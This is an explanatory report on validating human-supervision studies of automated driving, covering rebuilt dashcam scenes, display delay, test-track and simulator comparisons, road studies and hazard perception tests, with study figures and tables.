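The dashcam videos came without exact measurements of the camera's position, so Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on part of nuScenes, which has them. The typical error was about 11 cm for the camera's relative movement and 26 cm for the surface points within 20 m that they could check against laser measurements. Without the Street View images, reconstruction failed for more than half the scenes.

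Whole scenes were also 3 to 9 m from their true position on the map. Participants wouldn't notice, because the road and everything on it would have shifted together, but the error would matter if the simulator used a separate map to decide whether the car had left its lane. The recovered scenes also lack traffic light states, so a researcher who wanted to stage a red-light failure would have to add them.

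To test picture quality, Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt 100 scenes while holding back every tenth frame, then compared the software's version of those frames with the originals. Adding their depth estimates improved one standard measure of how similar the pictures look by 14%, and by 20% for traffic cones. The held-back frames lay between others on the same path, so this is a fair test of what a participant would see when braking, but we can infer little from it about what they would see when swerving off that path.

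Ghosh and colleagues give examples but no measurements for views away from the dashcam's path. Moving the camera sideways exposes surfaces that the dashcam did not record, and they used an AI video generator to fill the gaps. The results may look convincing, but nobody can check them against the real street without footage of those surfaces.

Other researchers have measured how quickly pictures get worse. They often use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares a drawn picture with a real one:

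PSNR = 10 log₁₀(*P*² / *E*),

where *P* is the highest possible pixel value and *E* is the average squared error. In *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark* (2024), one method's score fell from 21.5 to 16.4 decibels when the camera had to show views unlike those in the recording. That sounds like a fall of a quarter, but the scale is logarithmic, and the squared error more than tripled. When the camera both shifted and turned, as it would in a swerve, the same method's score fell from 21.6 to 14.8, and the squared error rose almost fivefold.

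*WildCity* (2026) compares views 1, 3 and 5 m to the side of the recorded path, and every method tested got worse as the distance increased. A traffic lane is usually 3 to 3.7 m wide, so a participant who swerved into the next lane would be far enough from the path for this to matter, but one who only steered the car back to the middle of its lane might stay within a metre of it.

Researchers are making progress on both halves of this problem, the background and the other vehicles. *Driving View Synthesis on Free-form Trajectories with Generative Prior* (2024) uses AI-generated images to improve views up to 3 m off the path. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) generates a complete car from a single view of it, so that participants can see the far side when they drive round it. Zhao, Liao and colleagues trained their software on about 600,000 images of real vehicles and, like Ghosh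 and colleagues, tested the result with driving software.

### What delay and bad pictures would do to the results

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put people in a street rebuilt from recorded footage and measured how they take over the driving. Simulators for studying people are available, including the open-source one that Ebel, Miazga and colleagues (2026) describe in *MRDRIVE*, but researchers would have to connect a rebuilt street to one and check that the timing and image quality were good enough.

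If the picture lags behind the simulation by 0.2 seconds, participants see a car travelling at 50 km/h 2.8 m behind its simulated position. They also see each hazard 0.2 seconds late, so response times measured by the simulator's clock will be 0.2 seconds too long. The researcher can measure this delay and subtract it from the first response time.

Subtracting the delay can't correct the measurements of the rest of the takeover. A participant who turns the wheel to avoid a cyclist sees nothing happen at first, may turn it further and then has to steer back. If the car is pointing 5 degrees away from the road's direction, it moves another 24 cm sideways during the delay. The researcher might mistake the resulting swerve for panic. The delay would also make braking look harsher than in a real car, because people may press harder when the first press seems to do nothing.

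Gaussian splatting itself can be fast enough to avoid a long delay. In *GSAVS*, Wilson (2024) drew streets and vehicles made entirely of splats in real time. The generator that Ghosh and colleagues used to fill gaps is harder to use with a live participant, because it completes a video along a path the researcher has already chosen. *Driving View Synthesis on Free-form Trajectories with Generative Prior* runs its generator in advance, so the simulator only has to draw splats during the drive.

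Poor image quality could bias the results in either direction. A blurred pedestrian takes longer to recognize, which would lengthen response times and increase misses. But if the automation's mistake is to drift out of its lane, the picture may start to smear as soon as it does. Participants could learn to brake when the scenery looks strange, and the researcher would overestimate how well they notice drifting. Including some correct lane changes with the same smearing would show whether participants are reacting to the smearing rather than the mistake.

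The most serious errors would be in the places where participants look before swerving. If the dashcam never filmed the far side of a parked lorry, the software has to generate what is there. It might show an empty lane where there was a cyclist, or a solid object where the road was clear. The participant would then be reacting to invented detail, even if the rest of the scene was accurate.

For now, the most promising use of rebuilt footage is probably a study in which people can brake but the car stays on its recorded path. Before running it, the researcher could show the original clips to one group and the rebuilt versions to another. In both, the car would drive exactly as it did in the recording, and viewers would have no working controls. If the people watching the rebuilt versions respond later or miss more hazards, the images aren't good enough yet for the braking study.

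## Checking the results against test tracks and public roads

The best test of recorded footage would be to expose people to the same automation failure on video and in a real car, then compare their responses. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this for supervision. The closest evidence comes from simulators, test tracks, public roads and the video tests that some countries use to license drivers.

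### How a validation study would work

A test track is the best place to start because researchers can repeat an event there almost exactly. For example, a participant could supervise an automated car as it follows a robot-controlled car, which suddenly changes lanes and reveals a stationary inflatable car. A camera at the driver's eye height would film one run for other participants to watch.

Testing people in three settings would be more informative than testing them in two. One group would watch the film at home and press the space bar, a second would watch it from the seat of a parked car and press the brake pedal, and a third would sit in the moving car. If the first two groups differ, the cause is probably the screen, the keyboard or distractions at home. If the last two differ, it is the real view, the motion, the danger or the working brakes.

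When participants already expect hazards, each person can take part in all three settings in a varied order, with different events in each. In a study of distraction, NHTSA tested the same 48 people in two settings, giving them three versions of a detection task both while driving and while not driving. A surprise failure works only once per person, so the researcher has to assign each participant to one setting at random. Everyone should agree beforehand to come to the track if asked, or the home group will include people who would never have made the trip.

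Timing should start at the same point in every setting, such as the first frame that shows the obstacle. In the car, a footwell camera can record when the driver's foot starts to move, which is more comparable to a key press in the simulator than the moment the brakes come on.

To test relative validity, the researcher must compare two conditions, such as two warning displays, both on video and in the car. The researcher then estimates the difference between the displays in each setting. If both confidence intervals lie on the same side of zero, the results favor the same display in both settings.

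Absolute validity is harder to show. A study that finds no significant difference between video and car may have had too few participants. Suppose 40 people take part in both conditions and respond 0.15 seconds faster to the video on average, and the standard deviation of the difference across people is 0.6 seconds. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 seconds faster to 0.04 seconds slower, which includes zero, so an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference.

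An equivalence test instead assesses whether the difference is small enough to ignore. The researcher sets the largest acceptable difference in advance, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls within that limit. Here the interval runs from 0.31 seconds faster to 0.01 seconds slower. If the limit is 0.2 seconds, the time a car takes to travel 2.8 m at 50 km/h, the study has not shown absolute validity.

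Comparing miss rates takes many more people. If 28% of people miss the failure in both settings, a study needs about 345 people per setting to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within 10 percentage points of each other. Online viewers cost little to recruit, so the team could use 1,000 of them and about 210 people on the track. That would still be a large track study. One American project that staged a surprise event for users of Level 2 cars tested 96 people.

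### Simulators compared with real cars

Research on collision warnings provides a good model for matching events. In *Replicating Test Track Protocols in a Simulator*, Brown, Marshall and colleagues repeated a test-track experiment in an advanced driving simulator. Two earlier studies had seemed to disagree about which warnings helped drivers respond faster. Warning sounds had helped in a simulator, but only a tug on the seat belt had helped on a track.

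Participants drove at about 35 mph behind another car and occasionally had to read numbers from a display to one side. While they were looking at it, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stopped car. The table gives the average time left before a collision at each point.

| Moment | Test track | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to start the number task | 5.41 s | 5.52 s |
| First numbers appear | 3.12 s | 3.33 s |
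| Warning | 2.06 s | 2.12 s |
| Driver stops looking at the numbers | 1.03 s | 1.16 s (video coding) or 0.44 s (eye tracker) |

The timing of the event matched closely. The measures have to match too, as the last row shows. In the simulator, the eye tracker and the people coding the video differed by 0.72 seconds, far more than the 0.13 seconds between the track and the video-coded simulator result. A team that used an eye tracker in one setting and video coding in the other could easily mistake the difference between methods for a difference in behaviour.

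In a study where all the participants drove the car themselves, Brown and colleagues concluded that a simulator can reproduce results from a track if researchers match the events carefully. The evidence is fairly thin because only 36 people completed the study, an average of six for each combination of warning and course. The team dropped another 20, mostly for being too far from the car ahead or not looking away when the event began.

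Comparisons involving automation are rarer. In one, 26 people handed over and resumed control in a simulator, and 12 did so in a Tesla Model S on a public motorway. People generally resumed control faster on the road, so the simulator's times lacked absolute validity. The researchers reported strong correlations between the two settings and concluded that relative validity was high. But the car prompted every takeover, so the study did not test whether people notice a failure when there is no warning.

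Ratings are easier to collect in both settings. To validate a simulator for automation research, Tomasevic, Horberry and colleagues (2019) asked 20 people for ratings in on-road and simulated driving (*Validation of a Driving Simulator for Research Into Human Factors Issues*). In another comparison, drivers gave largely similar opinions of lane-keeping systems in a moving simulator and a real car. Such agreement supports using a simulator to collect opinions, but people can rate a system similarly in both settings and still take over at different times.

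Researchers often use simulators without checking them against the road. In *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, Wynne, Beanland and Salmon found 44 studies that directly compared simulated driving with real driving, which they describe as relatively scarce evidence given how often researchers use simulators. About half of the studies found absolute or relative validity, and a third found that the simulator's results were not valid. More realistic simulators were not consistently more valid.

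Some papers defend their use of a simulator by pointing out that simulators are common in this kind of research. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* argues on this basis that testing people in a simulator does not undermine its findings, but concedes that the changes seen within ten minutes might take longer to appear in a real car.

Agreement between two simulators does not show that their results hold on real roads. *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* tested 30 experienced drivers on the road and in two simulators. Results from the two simulators largely agreed, but people's performance in them was only weakly related to their errors on the road. Two browser-based simulators could likewise give matching results that are wrong about how people supervise real cars.

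### Drivers who crashed with their eyes on the obstacle

The strongest evidence that drivers can notice a hazard and still supervise badly comes from a Swedish test track. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car in three experiments. After 30 minutes, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. In the two experiments analysed for crashes, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

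These drivers knew they were responsible. The researchers had explained the system's limits, with examples such as objects in the lane, and drivers who looked away too much got reminders. Drivers without reminders sometimes looked away for as long as 40 seconds. Reminders helped keep drivers' eyes on the road but did not make them understand that they had to act.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the recordings of the 76 drivers to find out what each one did and when. The car travelled at up to 70 km/h, with a person in the back seat standing in for the automation. The car neither braked nor gave a warning.

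| Time before reaching the object | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 s | The object is first visible as the car comes over a crest |
| 8 s | The car ahead hides it again |
| About 7.5 s (median) | Drivers show surprise |
| 3.5 s | The car ahead starts to change lanes |
| 2.5 s | The object is fully visible |
| 1.3–1.6 s (median) | Drivers start to steer |

Drivers took about six seconds to go from surprise to steering. The object was out of sight for much of that time, but many drivers were also waiting for the car to deal with it. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act. About a third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered.

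Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Of the 30 drivers who had to do so, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to. A hands-on rule might still help when the car steers the wrong way.

All 21 drivers who crashed reported high trust in the automation, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. But another 25 drivers reported high trust and avoided the object, so trust alone does not explain the crashes. The researchers also asked about trust after the event, and someone who has just driven into a garbage bag without reacting may say they trusted the car because that explains what they did.

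The crash rate may not apply to public roads. The test had no other traffic, the stationary car was a balloon, and a researcher sat in the back. Some drivers may have assumed nobody would let them hit anything dangerous. With 76 people, the rate also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

If a browser study showed this event and asked viewers to press a key when they noticed a hazard, most of the drivers who crashed would probably have counted as detecting it. Asking viewers to press when they would take over is better, although someone who would have waited in the car might still press at home to be safe. A key press also wouldn't show how people tried to avoid the object. Only 6 of the 76 drivers braked, and nearly all the others who responded steered.

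The experiment could also help researchers find out what a key press measures. Drivers showed surprise at the stationary car a median of 8.5 seconds before reaching it, compared with 6.5 seconds for the bag, but they started to steer at about the same time for both. A researcher could film both versions and show them to viewers. If viewers press earlier for the car, they are probably pressing when they notice the object. If they press at about the same time for both, the key press is probably closer to a decision to act.

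### Smaller after-effects on a test track

Simulator studies have found that people who have just taken over from automation respond later and swerve or brake more sharply than people who were driving all along. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, looked for these after-effects in a real car and found that they were smaller.

Seventeen Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, followed another car round a test track. They steered through a zone of traffic cones four times: once for practice, once during normal driving, once after 4.5 minutes of automation and once after 14 minutes. The system resembled Level 3, so the participants played a game on a tablet until the car asked them to take over.

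| Average | Driving throughout | After 4.5 minutes of automation | After 14 minutes of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from request to takeover | – | 2.91 s | 3.53 s |
| Time left before the first cone when steering began | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
| Highest speed | 64.7 km/h | 68.1 km/h | 68.0 km/h |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |

Nobody crashed, and drivers started steering slightly earlier after automation than when they had been driving throughout, but they also drove a little faster and cornered a little harder. The longer takeover time after 14 minutes came mostly from four people who did not hold the buttons down long enough and had to try again. Without those four, the average takeover time was 3.12 seconds.

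Simulators may exaggerate after-effects, but the smaller effects on the test track could also be due to differences in the event. In the simulator studies that found a delay, the request to take over came at the same moment as the hazard. On the track, it came five to seven seconds before the cones were visible, which gave most people time to get ready. The track drivers had also practised and were driving at 60 to 70 km/h, whereas simulator studies typically use speeds above 100 km/h. Pipkorn and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the test track or the timing explains the smaller effects. Running the same event in a simulator and on a track would separate the two explanations.

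A single figure for takeover time is of little use. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a review of 129 studies in which the average time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on things like how much warning people got and whether they were holding something.

### Weeks of supervising on public roads

Some changes in supervision take longer than an experimental session to appear. Thirty commuters around Salt Lake City, all new to Level 2 automation, each drove one of five cars equipped with it to work for six to eight weeks. On one randomly chosen day each week, the researchers told them not to use the automation. The researchers filmed the drivers and coded 297 hours of motorway driving, 124 of them with the automation on.

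Drivers showed more signs of fatigue, such as yawning and heavy eyelids, with the automation on than when they chose to drive themselves. But on days when they had to drive themselves, they showed about as many signs as with the automation on. The most likely explanation is that people turn the automation on when the road is dull, and a dull road makes them tired either way. They also used it less in heavy traffic and bad weather. Without the days when drivers were assigned to drive themselves, the results of a road study would have suggested that the automation caused the extra fatigue.

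As the weeks passed, drivers used their phones more, whether or not the automation was on. Those who got warnings from the car also got them more often, nearly always for not keeping enough pressure on the steering wheel. That suggests they were becoming more relaxed, though someone can watch the road with their hands off the wheel. Only 12 people remained in the study in week eight. The researchers did not stage any failures, so the study does not show whether drivers became worse at catching them.

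In another road study, people did a detection task while driving a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, with and without automation. Their performance declined more during a drive when the automation was on. Greenlee and colleagues found the same pattern in vigilance in 2024 when they compared supervising with driving in a simulator. Performance in the road study also differed between the cars. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, which the researchers attributed to the design of the displays. Footage from one model may therefore be a poor guide to how people supervise another. The detection task measures alertness, and people who respond slowly might still notice a red light.

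Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined earlier studies in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* and found that drivers were more likely to glance away from the road and do other things when partial automation was on. Online participants who have agreed to watch a video for 20 minutes may be more attentive than these drivers.

Real supervision can also be much busier than watching a video. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022), 30 people drove a Toyota Corolla on Dutch roads. They overruled its lane-centring 3.1 times a minute and kept a foot on or above the pedals for about two-thirds of the time that the car was controlling its speed. The system cannot keep the car in its lane without the driver's help, so people supervising a more capable car probably do much less.

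Stapel and colleagues also asked participants to squeeze a sensor under the thumb whenever they felt at risk, a measure that had worked in a simulator. On the road, 15 people sometimes forgot to squeeze it, 15 sometimes squeezed it late, and only 8 had no difficulty. A validation study should therefore rely mainly on things drivers do anyway, such as braking, steering and looking.

Opinions may not predict what people do in a real car either. Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *Want a Ride?*, found no link between 12 people's attitudes to self-driving cars and how often they intervened in one on a campus test lane. The sample is too small to rule out a link, and only three people intervened. Their interventions included both kinds that a supervision study has to tell apart. One person braked for a pedestrian when the car would have slowed anyway, and another steered away from an obstacle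 the car was heading towards.

A driver's inaction is also hard to interpret. In *Do you trust me?*, drivers who had spent a couple of hours with an automated car on public roads mostly let it swerve around a hazard that appeared suddenly. The paper takes this as a sign of trust, although it did not measure trust with a questionnaire. But some drivers may have had no time to react, or may have seen that the car was doing the right thing.

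### Video hazard tests and crash records

Hazard perception tests are the best-developed precedent for using recorded footage, because researchers have compared people's scores with how they drive on real roads. *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers’ hazard perception* describes a typical version. People watch clips of real traffic filmed from the driver's viewpoint and click on any road user who is about to force them to slow down or change course. Their score is their average response time, adjusted for differences between clips.

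Half of that test's 60 clips came from an earlier 30-clip version, and scores on the earlier version predicted how often people braked hard in everyday driving. People who respond slowly also tend to have more crashes. The review *Visual motion sensitivity and driving performance and safety* cites studies that found this link, some using records of past crashes and others following drivers after the test. The studies that followed drivers are more convincing, because having a crash may change how someone responds to hazards. *Effect of glaucoma on eye movement patterns and laboratory-based hazard detection ability* mentions a similar link among older drivers, based on self-reported crashes.

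The direction of the association is clearer than its size. There is no agreed figure for how much a slow score raises the risk of a crash, and it probably depends on the test, the drivers and which crashes the researchers count. Small differences are also hard to measure because crashes are rare. If 5% of fast responders and 6% of slow responders crashed within a year, for example, a study would need about 8,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference that small might matter to a licensing authority that tests everyone, but it would be useless for predicting whether a particular person will crash.

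*Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers* notes that hazard tests based on reaction time may fail to separate new drivers from experienced ones in developing countries, where people face more hazards on the road.

All of this evidence concerns people who were driving. A driver who notices a van pulling out has an obvious reason to brake, but a supervisor may wait for the car to brake, as the drivers on the Swedish track did. A supervisor could score very well on a hazard perception test and still crash because they expected too much of the automation. The tests also focus on other road users, so they do not measure whether people notice that their own car is about to run a red light.

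A comparable study of supervisors would need data on which crashes happened with the automation on and how far each person had driven with it on. Takeovers are much more common than crashes, so they would be more practical to study first. Researchers could give car owners a video supervision test, then use recordings from their cars to measure how soon they take over when the automation makes a mistake.

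### The evidence for five claims

Direct evidence for a claim based on recorded footage would come from testing supervisors on matching events on video and in a car. Evidence from simulators or from people doing the driving themselves is indirect. None of the five claims below has direct support.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors can detect a visible hazard | Indirect | Video scores predict hard braking among drivers, but supervisors may see a hazard and not act |
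| One display works better than another | Indirect | A simulator and a test track gave similar results for collision warnings, with people driving for themselves |
| A takeover takes a certain time | Absent | Fixed footage does not include a takeover, and even simulator times differed from those on the road |
| Supervisors become complacent over weeks or months | Absent | Road drivers changed over several weeks, but no comparison has followed video viewers for that long |
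| Supervisors with poor scores are more likely to crash | Indirect | Slow responders crash more often when driving, but nobody appears to have tested this for supervisors |
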